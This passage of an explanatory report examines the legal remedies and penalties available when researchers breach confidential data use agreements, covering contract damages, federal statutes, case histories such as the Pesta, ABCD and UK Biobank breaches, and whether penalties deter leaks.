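The MCC agreement also lets ICPSR report a breach to the agencies and foundations that fund or regulate research. ICPSR can do this "in its sole and absolute discretion", so it does not have to prove financial loss first.

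A large American university would probably lose far more money from suspended grants than from any damages ICPSR could win. But ICPSR can only report the violation, and the federal office might not act. The threat would also do little to deter a company or a foreign institute that has no American grants.

### What is a leak worth in money?

Damages for breach of contract are meant to compensate the injured party for its loss, not to punish. After a leak, ICPSR could probably claim for staff time and the cost of investigating. It would struggle to put a figure on the damage to its reputation, or on survey responses lost because people had heard about the leak. Most of the harm falls on respondents, and that harm is also hard to price because there is no market rate for an injury such as neighbours learning about a family's debts. A plaintiff who proves a breach but no loss usually receives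 nominal damages, a token sum such as one dollar.

A data owner and recipient can agree in advance on the sum owed for a breach, known as liquidated damages. American courts came to accept these clauses because an agreed sum was a valid alternative to an uncertain jury award when the actual loss was hard to calculate (International Franchise Association, 2026). The loss from a data leak is also hard to calculate. ICPSR's agreement does not include such a clause, but another data owner could add one.

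The owner cannot set the figure as high as it likes, because courts refuse to enforce a penalty. Many states follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. The Court of Appeals of Washington (1989) quotes its rule that the sum must be reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. New York's test is similar. In *Ames Linen Serv., Div. of Cortland Laundry, Inc. v Katz* (New York Courts), an appeals court upheld a clause and explained that the sum must be reasonably proportionate to the probable loss.

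A court may refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is too high, as New York's highest court did in 2020 in *Trustees of Columbia University v. D'Agostino Supermarkets*. D'Agostino, a supermarket chain, had agreed to pay Columbia about $262,000 in instalments to get out of a lease. If it missed a payment, it would owe all the remaining rent under the old lease, more than $1 million. It fell behind with about $176,000 still to pay. The court held that the larger sum was a penalty and awarded Columbia only the unpaid balance and interest. Judge Rivera cited the state's policy against "penalties or forfeitures for which there is no statutory authority". Two private parties cannot agree on a penalty far above the loss, though a legislature can set one.

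The rule is a serious obstacle to deterrence when leaks are hard to detect. Suppose a leak would cause a loss of $200,000 and the leaker has a one in ten chance of getting caught. If the contract sets damages at $200,000, the leaker's expected cost is only $20,000. Raising the expected cost to $200,000 would require damages of $2 million, and a court would probably refuse to enforce damages of ten times the loss.

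An owner can still make a substantial damages figure easier to defend by recording how it estimated the loss and by setting different sums for different breaches. If the sum is the same for a late deletion certificate as for a stolen file, it looks like a penalty.

### State universities, poor defendants and foreign courts

State universities have a defence that private ones lack. A state's sovereign immunity generally prevents private parties from suing it without its consent, and a body that counts as an "arm of the state" shares that immunity. In *Regents of the University of California v. Doe* (1997), a physicist sued the university, alleging that it had broken an agreement to employ him at a nuclear weapons laboratory. An appeals court allowed the suit because the federal government had promised to pay any judgment against the university. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed,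 holding that immunity depends on who is legally liable, not on who ultimately pays. By the same reasoning, a state university would not lose its immunity by buying insurance against data breaches.

The Supreme Court has since made it harder for some public bodies to claim immunity. In March 2026 it allowed two men injured by New Jersey Transit buses to sue the agency in other states. Howe reports in *Supreme Court rules that New Jersey Transit can be sued* that the court relied mainly on the agency's status as a separate corporation liable for its own judgments. Public universities with the same legal structure may lose their immunity too, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Recalibrates Sovereign Immunity for State-Created Entities* (2026). The law firm Patterson Belknap reports that a federal judge has already applied the ruling against New Jersey Transit in a dispute involving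 confidentiality agreements and trade secrets.

The result will vary by university, because it depends on the state law that created each one. The ruling also does not change the rules on suing a state in its own courts, where many states allow contract claims. MCC may be in a better position than a private data owner, because states have no immunity from suits by the federal government.

Individual researchers do not usually have this immunity, but they may have no money. A $500,000 judgment against a graduate student is worth only what the student can pay, and bankruptcy can wipe out many contract debts. Damages also do little to deter someone who has no money to lose.

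An agreement is even harder to enforce against a defendant abroad. ICPSR's agreement is open to foreign institutions, so ICPSR might win a case in Michigan and then have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. That court would apply its own rules, and many courts will enforce foreign awards of money but not foreign injunctions. Ending access may therefore be the only sanction ICPSR can be sure of imposing on a foreign institution.

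### Recipients who signed nothing

If a researcher passed ICPSR's data to a friend, ICPSR would have no contract to enforce against the friend, even if the friend knew the data were confidential. UK Biobank would be in the same position with a buyer of the UK Biobank file.

A data owner can sometimes act against people who did not sign the agreement. Someone who persuades a researcher to break it, for example by offering money for a file, may be liable for inducing the breach. A federal injunction can also bind people who have notice of it and are acting together with the defendant. A journalist who independently receives a copy would not normally fall into either group. In the Bolton case, the government wanted an injunction that would also bind his publisher, which it had not sued. ACLU of D.C.'s *United States v. Bolton* (2020) describes a brief in which the organisation urged the court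 to refuse, arguing that the order would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

Copyright also offers limited help. It can cover an original selection or arrangement of data, as UIDP notes, but generally not the facts, so someone who rewrites the leaked facts in their own words may not infringe the copyright.

### Taking the leaker's profits

The strongest contractual remedy comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a CIA officer, signed an agreement in 1968 not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. After leaving, he published a book about its work in South Vietnam without submitting it for review, though he had led officials to believe he would. The government sued him for skipping the review and accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information.

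An appeals court would have allowed the government only nominal damages, and perhaps punitive damages if it could prove to a jury that Snepp had deceived it. The Supreme Court thought this inadequate because the harm from such a book was "unquantifiable" and nominal damages were "certain to deter no one". It also thought that to win punitive damages, the government might have to reveal in court some of the secrets it was trying to protect.

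The court instead imposed a constructive trust, which required Snepp to hand over all his profits from the book, including about $60,000 he had already received. This remedy avoids measuring the harm, because the court only has to work out what the defendant earned. The government also did not have to show that the book revealed a secret, only that Snepp had not submitted it for review. ICPSR similarly requires researchers to submit all their results for review before showing them to outsiders, so it could prove a breach without proving that anyone had been identified.

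But a data owner could not be confident of getting the same remedy. The court relied on Snepp's "extremely high degree of trust" as a CIA officer, and his agreement described the job as a position of trust. ICPSR's researchers do not work for ICPSR, and their agreement has no similar statement. An owner could add a clause requiring researchers to hand over anything they earn from a breach. This should be easier to defend than a clause setting a large fixed sum, since it takes only what the researcher gained, though a court might still require a relationship of trust.

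Three justices dissented in Snepp's case. They argued that no statute, contract term or common-law rule authorised the remedy, and that the profits did not come from the breach, because the CIA would have had to approve a book with no classified information in it. The second objection would be weaker against someone who sold confidential data, because their profits would come directly from the disclosure.

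The remedy can produce large sums. In 2020 the government won a judgment of more than $5.2 million against Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, over his memoir and 56 speeches. The case was based only on his failure to submit them for review and was separate from the criminal charges over his alleged leaks (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States Obtains Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction Against Edward Snowden*, 2020). Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013 (Connecticut Public, 2020), which makes any assets he holds there harder to collect.

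The judgment took money that Snowden made by writing and speaking years after the leaks. If he had stayed silent after 2013, there would have been no such profits to take. The Supreme Court presented this limit as fair, since the remedy "reaches only funds attributable to the breach" and can't ruin a defendant who earned little. But the limit is a serious weakness for deterrence. People also leak out of conviction, anger or a wish to impress, and someone who posts a file for free has no profits to surrender, however much harm the file does. Even a leaker who wants money may not make any; the seller on Xianyu apparently found no buyer, so an order to hand over the proceeds would have recovered nothing.

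## How do some agreements borrow penalties from other laws?

A data owner whose contract offers only weak remedies can sometimes rely on a penalty that a legislature has already enacted. A statute-backed agreement is a data use agreement whose breach can also lead to penalties under a separate law. Two parties cannot create a crime by contract, so even if an agreement warns of prison, a court can convict a leaker only if the leak also violates the statute. The agreement and the statute often do not cover exactly the same conduct.

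### The education statistics licence

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), part of the US Department of Education's Institute of Education Sciences, licenses universities and other organisations to hold identifiable records about students and schools. NCES's *License Application Instructions* call the licence a contract, and an official with authority to bind the organisation must sign it. Everyone who will see the data, including typists and computer technicians, must also read the licence and the laws behind it, then swear an affidavit of nondisclosure before a notary. At ICPSR, by contrast, members of a research team only accept a pledge on a login screen.

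The licence, reprinted in NCES's *IES Data Security Application* (2023), allows "immediate revocation" for any violation. But the licensee has 30 days to object and the institute's director has another 45 to decide, so revocation could take two and a half months. Under the licence, a violation "may also be a violation of Federal criminal law", punishable by up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Some violations are not crimes, such as a university returning its files late.

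The felony is in section 183 of the Education Sciences Reform Act of 2002, which NCES's *Agency-Specific Laws* reproduces. One of the section's two offences closely resembles Title 13's and punishes present or former employees and staff of the department who have sworn an oath and knowingly disclose identifiable information. A university researcher may not count as staff, because the act lets the director swear in outsiders to "assist" with the institute's work, and a licensee is usually pursuing their own project.

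The second offence makes that question less important, because it applies to "any person", whether or not they have sworn an oath. It covers someone who uses the data to identify an individual and then knowingly discloses or uses the data for a non-statistical purpose. It also covers anyone who breaks the act's basic rules against non-research use and publications that identify people.

This fills two of the gaps in Title 13 and CIPSEA. A researcher who looks up a neighbour in an education survey and tells nobody has still used the data for a forbidden purpose, and so has probably committed a felony. The offence also appears to cover a co-author who never swore an oath and a journalist who publishes identifiable records, though the journalist could raise a First Amendment defence.

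The licence cites only the narrower offence by number. NCES seems to rely on the broader one for its public-use files, which have had identifying details removed or altered. It attaches a notice to these files warning that any attempt to work out who is in the data is illegal and that violators face the same felony penalties, although these users have sworn nothing. The affidavit is still useful for licensed data because it states the penalty just below the signature, which makes it hard for a leaker to claim ignorance.

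NCES also requires a warning on the computer that holds the data that unauthorised access "will Result in Prosecution". The institute, IES, can't promise that, because federal prosecutors decide whether to bring a case. An older IES manual was more realistic and described prosecution as following "reasonable efforts to achieve compliance". The institute's own enforcement power is the right to inspect a licensee's premises without notice, but it needs inspectors to use it. In March 2025 researchers feared that the government would cancel the licences. It did not, but the American Educational Research Association (AERA) advised them to submit requests for disclosure review soon because of substantial staff cuts at the institute.

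The licence also relies on section 183 for protection against compelled disclosure. The section makes identifiable information "immune from legal process", though it still contains the PATRIOT Act's exception for terrorism cases. The licence requires the university to tell the institute immediately if anyone demands the data.

### The Medicare and Medicaid agreement

Researchers who want identifiable Medicare or Medicaid records sign an agreement with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the two health insurance programmes. ResDAC, the centre that helps researchers apply, reproduces the text in its *Instructions for completing the RIF Data Use Agreement (DUA)* (2026). Under the contractual terms, the researchers' organisation must report a suspected violation within one hour of discovering it, stop using the data while CMS investigates, and bear the cost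 of any breach, including the cost of notifying patients if CMS requires it.

The penalties clause then names four criminal provisions, each aimed at different conduct.

The most important of these laws is section 1106(a) of the Social Security Act, which, according to the agreement, may apply to "any disclosure" inconsistent with the agreement's terms. The section bans anyone who obtains information from the agency from disclosing it, except as regulations or other federal laws allow. A violation is a felony with a maximum of five years in prison. CMS has written such regulations in the *General Administrative Requirements* of the Code of Federal Regulations. The ban applies to researchers who receive information from the agency, even if they have not taken an oath. The agreement helps a prosecutor by recording exactly what CMS permitted. But the statute refers to regulations rather than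 contracts, so a defendant could argue that breaking the agreement is not enough by itself to violate the statute.

The second provision, from the Privacy Act, makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly and wilfully obtain records under false pretences, with a fine of up to $5,000. The agreement matters more here because in it the applicant declares that the description of the study is complete and accurate and that the researcher has an adequate plan to destroy the data afterwards. It also records that CMS relies on these statements. A company that described a marketing project as a study of heart disease would have left written evidence of the pretence. The offence would not cover a researcher who applied honestly and decided to sell the data a year later.

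The third protects records of treatment for drug and alcohol problems, which Congress singled out because patients might otherwise avoid treatment. Since 2020, that law has itself borrowed its penalties from HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. They rise to ten years in prison for disclosing records for commercial advantage, personal gain or malicious harm. The fourth is the general law against stealing government property. The agreement supports its use by stating that CMS retains ownership of the files, including any that the researcher derives from them.

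The clause has a practical weakness as a deterrent because the agreement doesn't require each researcher to sign or swear anything. One authorised official acknowledges the penalties on the organisation's behalf, and a data custodian also signs. The statutes still apply to researchers who haven't signed, but penalties can't deter people who don't know about them. NCES's affidavit addresses this problem, though it has to be signed before a notary.

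### Genomic data and the emergency powers law

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, controls access to large collections of human genomic data. The access agreement is mostly an ordinary contract between NIH, the lead researcher and the researcher's institution. The researcher and institution must report violations within 24 hours and send a detailed account within three business days of that report. If they break the agreement, NIH can immediately suspend or revoke their access to all its controlled genomic datasets. The only other consequence in the clause on violations is unspecified "further compliance measures".

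The agreement does extend one statutory duty to the researchers. A certificate of confidentiality covers the data, and everyone NIH approves must obey it, even if NIH doesn't fund their work. The certificate protects participants' data from subpoenas but doesn't add a prison term for leaking it.

Since 8 April 2025, a much heavier penalty has applied to some transfers abroad. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) prohibits or restricts certain transactions that would give "countries of concern", or people and companies linked to them, access to Americans' data in bulk. The countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. For genomic data, the Code of Federal Regulations sets the bulk threshold at more than 100 Americans within 12 months, so even a small study can meet it. The rule applies even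 to de-identified data, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Issues Final Rule Restricting Flow of Bulk Sensitive Personal Data* (2025).

The penalties come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president respond to foreign threats by restricting transactions. Wilfully violating any regulation issued under the act is a crime. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Penalties for violations* (2025) gives the maximum as 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The government can also seek a civil penalty of $368,136, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is greater. Congress never passed a law on bulk genomic data. The 20-year maximum, four times as long as Title 13's, became available after President Biden issued an order in 2024 and the Justice Department defined the data and the countries. The Department of Justice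 describes the act as dealing with extraordinary threats that arise at least partly outside the United States, so it would be a poor basis for punishing a purely domestic leak.

How far the rule applies to NIH's data is not entirely clear, because the rule exempts transactions "conducted pursuant to a grant, contract, or other agreement" with the US government. In one example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), a hospital with a federal grant for genomic research hires a foreign laboratory covered by the rule and gives it bulk data. The grant makes this otherwise illegal arrangement lawful. If the grant paid only for equipment, the exemption would not cover the data transfer.

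NIH's data agreement is also an agreement with the government, so sharing that it authorises is probably exempt. A transfer that the agreement forbids is probably not "pursuant to" it, and so would not be exempt. On this reading, a researcher who breaks the contract could face the criminal penalty.

NIH closed much of the gap left by the exemption when its *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in the six countries from its controlled-access repositories, effective 4 April 2025. The ban is administrative, and NIH can enforce it only if it notices evasion. *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that NIH did not proactively check whether researchers followed specific security requirements such as encryption. NIH had learned of violations from researchers' own reports and from whistleblowers. None of the 40 violations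 that NIH confirmed between 2018 and 2024 involved an adversary country, according to MeriTalk, but such a system would be likely to miss a covert transfer.

The rule would also miss many leaks. Its ban on passing data to a country of concern covers sales, licences and similar commercial dealings, along with certain employment, vendor and investment agreements. An American who sold 500 people's genomes to a buyer in Beijing could face 20 years in prison, but posting the same file online for free would probably not be a covered transaction.

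For sales to other foreign buyers, the Justice Department relies on contracts instead. An American who sells bulk data to a Canadian company, for example, must include a contract term forbidding the company to resell the data to a country of concern, and must report any known or suspected breach.

### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act punishes people and organisations that knowingly submit false claims for federal money. Congress passed it in 1863 to deal with fraud by suppliers to the Union army, and the government can now also use it to enforce promises about data security.

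Suppose a university's research contract with the Defense Department requires specified protections for sensitive information, but the university never installs them and continues to send invoices. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a claim for payment can be false if it makes specific statements about the work and misleadingly omits a failure to meet a material requirement, meaning one that would matter to the government's decision to pay. The claim must also be made knowingly, but this includes reckless disregard of the truth, so the government need not prove intent to cheat.

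The university then owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Unlike a penalty clause in a contract, this multiple is enforceable because a statute sets it. Most cases settle before a court calculates the amount owed. In October 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million over allegations that it had not met cybersecurity requirements in 15 contracts and subcontracts involving the Defense Department or NASA. In September 2025 the Georgia Tech Research Corporation, which contracts for research at Georgia Tech, agreed to pay $875,000. The government alleged that a laboratory doing cyber-defence research had not run antivirus software and that the Defense Department had received a false security score. Neither institution admitted liability, and neither case depended on a leak.

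The act also makes detection more likely, because a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery, usually between 15 and 30 percent. Insiders brought both university cases. The whistleblower at Penn State, a former chief information officer of its Applied Research Laboratory, received $250,000.

In the earlier example of a $200,000 loss and a one in ten chance of getting caught, tripling the damages raises the expected cost from $20,000 to only $60,000. If the prospect of a reward also raised the chance of detection to one in three, the expected cost would equal the $200,000 loss.

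But damages under the act are based only on the government's financial loss, which may be far smaller than the harm to people whose records leak. The act also requires a claim for money, so it does not cover a university that receives data under a licence without billing the government, or a postgraduate who steals a file. State universities have some protection as well, because the Supreme Court held in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000) that a private whistleblower cannot use the act to sue a state agency. The act therefore gives organisations a reason to secure their data, but it has little effect on an individual determined to leak them.

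The table compares what sets off each penalty and whether Congress had to legislate for the particular kind of data.

| Source of the penalty | What triggers it | Did Congress act for this kind of data? |
|---|---|---|
| Education Sciences Reform Act, section 183 | Disclosing identifiable education data, or using them for a non-research purpose | Yes |
| Social Security Act, section 1106(a) | Disclosing information from the agency without legal permission | Yes, for the agency's records in general |
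| Privacy Act | Obtaining a federal record about a person under false pretences | No, it covers federal agencies' records of many kinds |
| Law on addiction treatment records | Using or disclosing protected treatment records unlawfully | Yes |
| Law against theft of government property | Stealing or wrongfully transferring something the government owns | No |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Breaking the Justice Department's rule on bulk data; prison requires a wilful violation | No, the executive branch chose the data |
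| False Claims Act | Knowingly claiming federal money while hiding a material breach of a security requirement | No |

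## What has happened when the rules were broken?

Researchers who broke the rules on restricted data have lost their access, and one lost a tenured job. No prosecution under section 214 of Title 13 or under CIPSEA appears in the Census Bureau's history of its confidentiality rules, in searches of Justice Department announcements or in published work on data access. There may still have been one, because none of these sources lists every federal case.

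### The search for a prosecution

The Census Bureau's *Census Confidentiality and Privacy*, which covers 1790 to 2002, traces the penalties for disclosure from a $500 fine in 1880 to up to two years in prison in 1910. Its account of how the safeguards developed mentions no trial for breaking them. The Congressional Research Service described the current penalties in 2025 and cited no case either.

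A search for criminal cases involving Census Bureau staff turns up corruption rather than data leaks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Census Bureau Program Manager Pleads Guilty to Kickback Scheme* describes a supervisor who conspired with a subcontractor to receive $790,000. Prosecutors are evidently willing to charge people at the Bureau when they learn of a crime.

The British record looks similar. In *Teaching researchers about data protection law*, Green, Ritchie and Tilbrook give "the lack of successful prosecutions" as one reason researchers do not find criminal penalties credible.

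A case could have escaped notice because US Attorneys do not announce every guilty plea. A prosecutor might also charge a census leak as theft of government property or as a computer crime, and then section 214 might not appear in the record. Only a search of federal case records by charge, covering several decades, could come close to settling the question.

Prosecutors have used the tax offence that resembles section 214. *Unauthorized disclosure of information*, by TRAC, a research organisation that compiles data on federal enforcement, shows two prosecutions under that offence in fiscal year 2026. The best-known person prosecuted under it is Charles Littlejohn, a contractor at the Internal Revenue Service who leaked Donald Trump's tax records to one news organisation and those of thousands of other wealthy people to another. He pleaded guilty, and in January 2024 a judge sentenced him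 to five years in prison, the maximum.

An outsider working with confidential government records can therefore go to prison under an offence structured much like Title 13's. One possible reason for the contrast with census data is that a famous person's leaked tax return makes news, so the government learns of the leak, while a leaked survey record about an unknown household may attract no attention.

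### Disclosures by the government itself

In 1850 Thomas McKennan, the Secretary of the Interior, wrote to the marshals who ran the census that some of their assistants had exposed people's business affairs out of curiosity or for profit. He said the assistants had no right to do this. But that year's census act had no confidentiality provision, so he could not charge them under it.

The penalties Congress introduced applied to enumerators and clerks, while the director of the census kept wide discretion to release names. President Taft's proclamation for the 1910 census promised that it had "nothing to do with taxation, with army or jury service". The Bureau nevertheless released records from that census to draft boards during the war, with the approval of the Solicitor General, who advised in June 1917 that the director could lawfully supply names and ages. A similar opinion followed in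 1920, when the Justice Department wanted to know the citizenship of people in Toledo, Ohio, for deportation cases. The next year, the Bureau's clerks compiled lists of names and addresses for several states that wanted to find people who could not read.

These disclosures probably affected more people than any researcher's breach on record, but nobody could have been prosecuted for them. Congress stopped them by passing a stricter census act in 1929. When the Women's Bureau, another federal agency, then asked for the names, addresses and occupations of women in Rochester, New York, the Attorney General decided that the new law forbade their release.

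It is harder to say whether the Bureau broke the rules during the Second World War. It produced detailed tabulations for small areas that the army used in interning Japanese Americans, and in 1943 it supplied the list of 79 names under wartime powers. In 2000, more than half a century after any offence would have taken place, the Bureau's director, Kenneth Prewitt, apologised for its part in the internment. He thought the evidence unclear on whether anyone had illegally revealed individual records, and wrote that the Bureau should have the benefit of the doubt.

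In 1980, four FBI agents arrived at the census office in Colorado Springs with a warrant to seize completed forms for an investigation into faked questionnaires and payroll fraud. A census employee alerted her superiors and tried to persuade the agents that the warrant did not override Title 13. That evening the Census Bureau's director, Vincent Barabba, tracked down the FBI's director at a restaurant in Washington, and they agreed that the Census Bureau would keep custody of the forms.

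Officials then put the forms in a room with two locks. The FBI held one key and the Census Bureau the other, and only sworn census employees could go in. The Bureau sent experienced interviewers back to the households, compared the new answers with the old ones and reported the discrepancies without revealing anyone's answers.

Section 214 would not have applied to the agents, because they had not sworn the census oath. It might have applied to the employee if she had handed them the forms, though she could have cited the warrant in her defence. The forms stayed confidential because she knew the rule and her director was willing to contact someone after hours, though the criminal penalty may have strengthened her resolve.

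### Inspections without published results

Inspections might show how common these breaches are, even if courts rarely see them. Federal agencies have licensed data to outside researchers since 1990, starting with NCES, the education statistics agency. Massell and Zayatz, in *Data Licensing Agreements at U.S. Government Agencies and Research Organizations*, describe how NCES and the National Science Foundation shared a team of inspectors who visited licence holders without warning. A contractor staffed the team with security officers who had experience protecting information for more traditional security agencies.

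IES, NCES's parent institute, tells new licensees that they will probably receive such a visit. According to its published inspection procedures, the inspectors interview the project's leader or a senior official, check the site against its security plan and tour the computer facilities. They ask, among other things, whether anyone has copied the data or used them elsewhere. If they find a problem, the objective under an IES guideline is "to provide advice and assistance to achieve compliance".

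Neither the procedures nor Massell and Zayatz's paper reports how many sites the inspectors visited or what share of them broke the rules. This is a serious gap because unannounced visits are one of the few ways to find unreported breaches. Massell and Zayatz do pass on the impressions of staff who ran licensing schemes. People signed agreements without learning all the conditions, and sometimes a new person took charge of the data and nobody told the agency. Researchers "tend to innocently forget the rules", so the agency had to keep reminding them.

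A 2017 audit gives figures for contractors, but not for licence holders. The Education Department's inspector general examined 95 employees at the institute's five largest contractors, 81 of whom needed a security screening to work with student data. The auditors found fault in nearly half of those 81 cases (Sparks, 2017, *Audit Faults IES’ Method of Screening Contractors*). Poor screening makes it easier for an untrustworthy person to reach the data, but the figure does not show that anyone misused them.

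NIH's 40 confirmed cases are the closest thing to a count of violations by researchers, but the true number could be much higher because NIH relied on people to report them.

### Bryan Pesta and NIH's genetic data

Bryan Pesta's case is the clearest example of a severe sanction without a prosecution. Pesta was a tenured business professor at Cleveland State University in Ohio. In 2019 he and three co-authors published a paper arguing that genetic ancestry helps explain differences in cognitive test scores between Black and white Americans, a conclusion that mainstream geneticists reject. The paper used genetic and cognitive data on young people in Philadelphia, which Pesta had obtained from NIH under a data use agreement.

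Other academics complained about the paper. NIH concluded that Pesta had broken its conditions and withdrew his access to the data. The university investigated separately and dismissed him in 2022.

NIH had no power to dismiss anyone, but the university did, and as a party to the agreement it also had its own standing with NIH to protect. Losing a tenured job is a heavy penalty, probably heavier than any damages NIH could have won in court.

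A Title 13-style offence would probably not have changed the outcome, because it does not cover unapproved use on its own. The paper described groups and did not name participants. A prosecutor would have needed evidence that Pesta gave individual records to somebody who was not entitled to them, and would then have had to persuade a court that genetic records without names still identified people.

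Pesta also sued, arguing that the university had punished him for the content of his research. A criminal defendant could have made the same argument to a jury, and the prosecutor would have had to prove the case beyond a reasonable doubt. Universities and funders are better placed than a criminal court to decide whether a study stayed within its approved purpose.

The Census Bureau's access system might have made more difference than its criminal penalty. Researchers at its data centres must describe in advance the results they want to take out, and the Bureau holds them to that description. A Bureau employee checks the output before it leaves. Under such a system, Pesta would not have held his own copy of the data, and a reviewer would have had a chance to notice that the results did not match the project.

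### The ABCD study

A second NIH case involves the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which has followed nearly 12,000 American children since they were nine or ten. It collects brain scans, genetic samples and test results. In January 2026 *The New York Times* reported that a group of fringe researchers had obtained the study's data and used them in papers claiming to find biological evidence of racial differences in intelligence. As in Pesta's case, the researchers had published their work, so outsiders could see how they had used the data.

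Whether a Title 13-style offence would cover this kind of misuse depends on how each person got the data. An approved researcher who ran a forbidden analysis would be in the same position as Pesta. A sworn researcher who knowingly passed children's records to unapproved colleagues could be prosecuted, but the colleagues who wrote the papers could not.

Contractual sanctions have a similar limit, because NIH cannot suspend the access of someone who never had an account. According to Massell and Zayatz, the University of Michigan once addressed part of this problem by opening restricted files from its Health and Retirement Study only to projects led by someone with a current federal research grant or contract. The university's main sanction was to report violators to federal funders, so it wanted users who had federal funding to lose. Such a rule also shuts out honest researchers who have no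 grant.

A criminal offence covering anyone who knowingly receives or uses the data, like the broader offence in the education statistics law, would reach further than Title 13. Even the education offence might not fit the ABCD case, because it targets non-research uses and publications that identify people, and whoever wrote these papers would presumably say they were doing research.

### What UK Biobank could do to those responsible

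UK Biobank's agreement let it ban the Second Xiangya Hospital within weeks of the attempted sale in April 2026, but gave it no comparable power over the postgraduate who had offered the file.

The response with the widest effect came when UK Biobank shut its platform to everyone, including researchers who had done nothing wrong. This was a safety measure, not a punishment, but it shows how hard it is for a data owner to target its response when it cannot tell which other users might also break the rules.

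A sworn oath backed by the threat of prison might have made the registered colleague more reluctant to lend out a login, if that is what happened, but it would not have bound the postgraduate. Even if a British statute had covered them both, a prosecutor would have had little prospect of bringing either to trial, because Britain has no extradition treaty with China. The Chinese authorities could act under their own laws, but UK Biobank could not make them do so.

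Green and Ritchie, in *The UK Biobank breach shows the need for data management training*, argue that researchers' uploads of UK Biobank data to GitHub are understandable in a research culture that rewards openness and quick sharing. UK Biobank can end a researcher's access for this, but a criminal offence like Title 13's would do little to prevent uploads made by mistake.

Green and Ritchie put more of the blame on how UK Biobank gave access, and point out that it still made exceptions allowing downloads after it moved to a secure platform. They compare a well-run system to a reference library, where readers can study the books but not take them home, and they want someone independent to check every result before release. Such a check could have stopped the exported file before it reached Xianyu, whatever law applied to the person exporting it.

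### Breaches that nobody reports

All three cases became known because the people involved acted in public. Pesta and the users of the ABCD data published papers, and the seller of the UK Biobank file advertised it on a shopping site. Somebody who sold a file privately, or looked up a former spouse and told no one, would have left much less evidence, so the known cases are a poor guide to what a careful leaker does.

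Data owners also have reasons to keep quiet. Publicizing a breach may discourage the people who supply the data, and it raises questions about the owner's security. Green and colleagues call this an "obvious disincentive" to publicity. An owner can solve its immediate problem by privately withdrawing a researcher's access, without creating a court record or issuing a press release. ICPSR's sanctions, for instance, can involve almost no one outside the archive and the researcher's university.

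Green and colleagues nevertheless believe that real breaches of confidentiality in research are extremely rare. They say breaches of operating procedures are fairly common and generally easy to prove, while real breaches are "very difficult to prove". They know the field well, and the National Research Council partly supports their view. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics had followed American families for more than 35 years without a known disclosure, and the public had been able to use records from the Retirement History Survey for more than 30.

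But an owner may also fail to notice a breach that is very difficult to prove. The National Research Council points out that people identified in a data file out of curiosity may never find out. Surveys of the public do not help much either. In a 1993 Harris survey, between 3 and 15 percent of people believed somebody had improperly disclosed their medical information, depending on which person or organisation the question concerned. Nobody knows how accurate those answers were, and some respondents may have been thinking of lawful disclosures to insurers.

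Owners could make leaks easier to trace. Massell and Zayatz mention a computer "fingerprint", a hidden mark that differs in each researcher's copy, so that a leaked file can be traced to the researcher who received it. This would provide better evidence for a contract claim or a prosecution, but only if somebody found the file. Notes of the important facts copied out by hand would not carry the mark.

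## Does the threat of prison deter researchers more than the loss of access?

The threat of prison probably doesn't deter most career researchers more than the loss of access does. They are much more likely to lose access than to go to prison, and losing access would end work they want to continue. But nobody seems to have directly tested how researchers respond to the two threats, and the answer is different for someone who intends to leak one file and never needs data again.

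### The case for penalties

The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, argues in a short note that writers on data privacy often overlook penalties. It says people comply almost perfectly with tax rules when they face both penalties and a high chance of detection. If researchers responded similarly, significant, effectively enforced penalties would make leaks rarer, and data owners could release more information without increasing the overall risk.

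The tax evidence supports detection as a deterrent more clearly than severe penalties. American employers report wages to the Internal Revenue Service and withhold tax from them. The service estimated that for 2011 to 2013 people misreported about 1 percent of this income, but about 55 percent of income that nobody else reports, which includes much small-business income. The penalties for evasion are the same for both, so the difference must come mostly from the chance of getting caught and from withholding, which leaves employees little opportunity to cheat. A leaked research file is more like the small-business income, because nobody else reports to the data owner what the researcher did with it.

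The National Research Council's 2005 panel recommended that agencies license data to more researchers, and accepted that this might raise the risk of disclosure. In return, it wanted licences to include audits and legal penalties for wilful misuse. After a serious violation involving Health and Retirement Study data, the investigator, and possibly the entire institution, could lose all current and future funding from the sponsoring agency.

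The panel also thought that people who use public data files should face penalties like those in the education statistics law. It conceded that the penalties might be hard to enforce, but valued the legal sanction as "an expression of professional norms". On this view, a criminal penalty can be useful even if nobody expects to go to prison, because it shows researchers how serious the rule is.

Penalties may also make data owners more willing to share. The panel observed that the duty to protect respondents falls mainly on those who collect the data, so they have a reason to refuse access. NCES, whose data are protected by some of the broadest criminal penalties, also used licences the most. This fits the Tax Policy Center's argument, although NCES may have had other reasons to share.

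The panel had little evidence that penalties prevent breaches. An early review of NCES's audits found only carelessness, and nobody received a penalty. A 2003 review concluded that weak enforcement across the government contributed to violations, but most if not all of those were also careless or procedural. The panel pointed out that an agency can't know whether its penalties work if it doesn't know how many breaches it has. Agencies and researchers had generally resisted proposals to study this. The panel thought that penalties "are not enough" without training and ethical norms.

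### The case for cooperation

The main critics of relying on threats are three British specialists in data access, Elizabeth Green, Felix Ritchie and Richard Welpton. In *Addressing the human factor in data access*, Ritchie and Welpton (2014) describe the usual approach as "policing", in which the data owner tells researchers the rules and the penalties, then checks that they comply. They think this misjudges researchers, who are playing what game theorists call a repeated game. A researcher who wants data for future papers already has a reason to protect the system.

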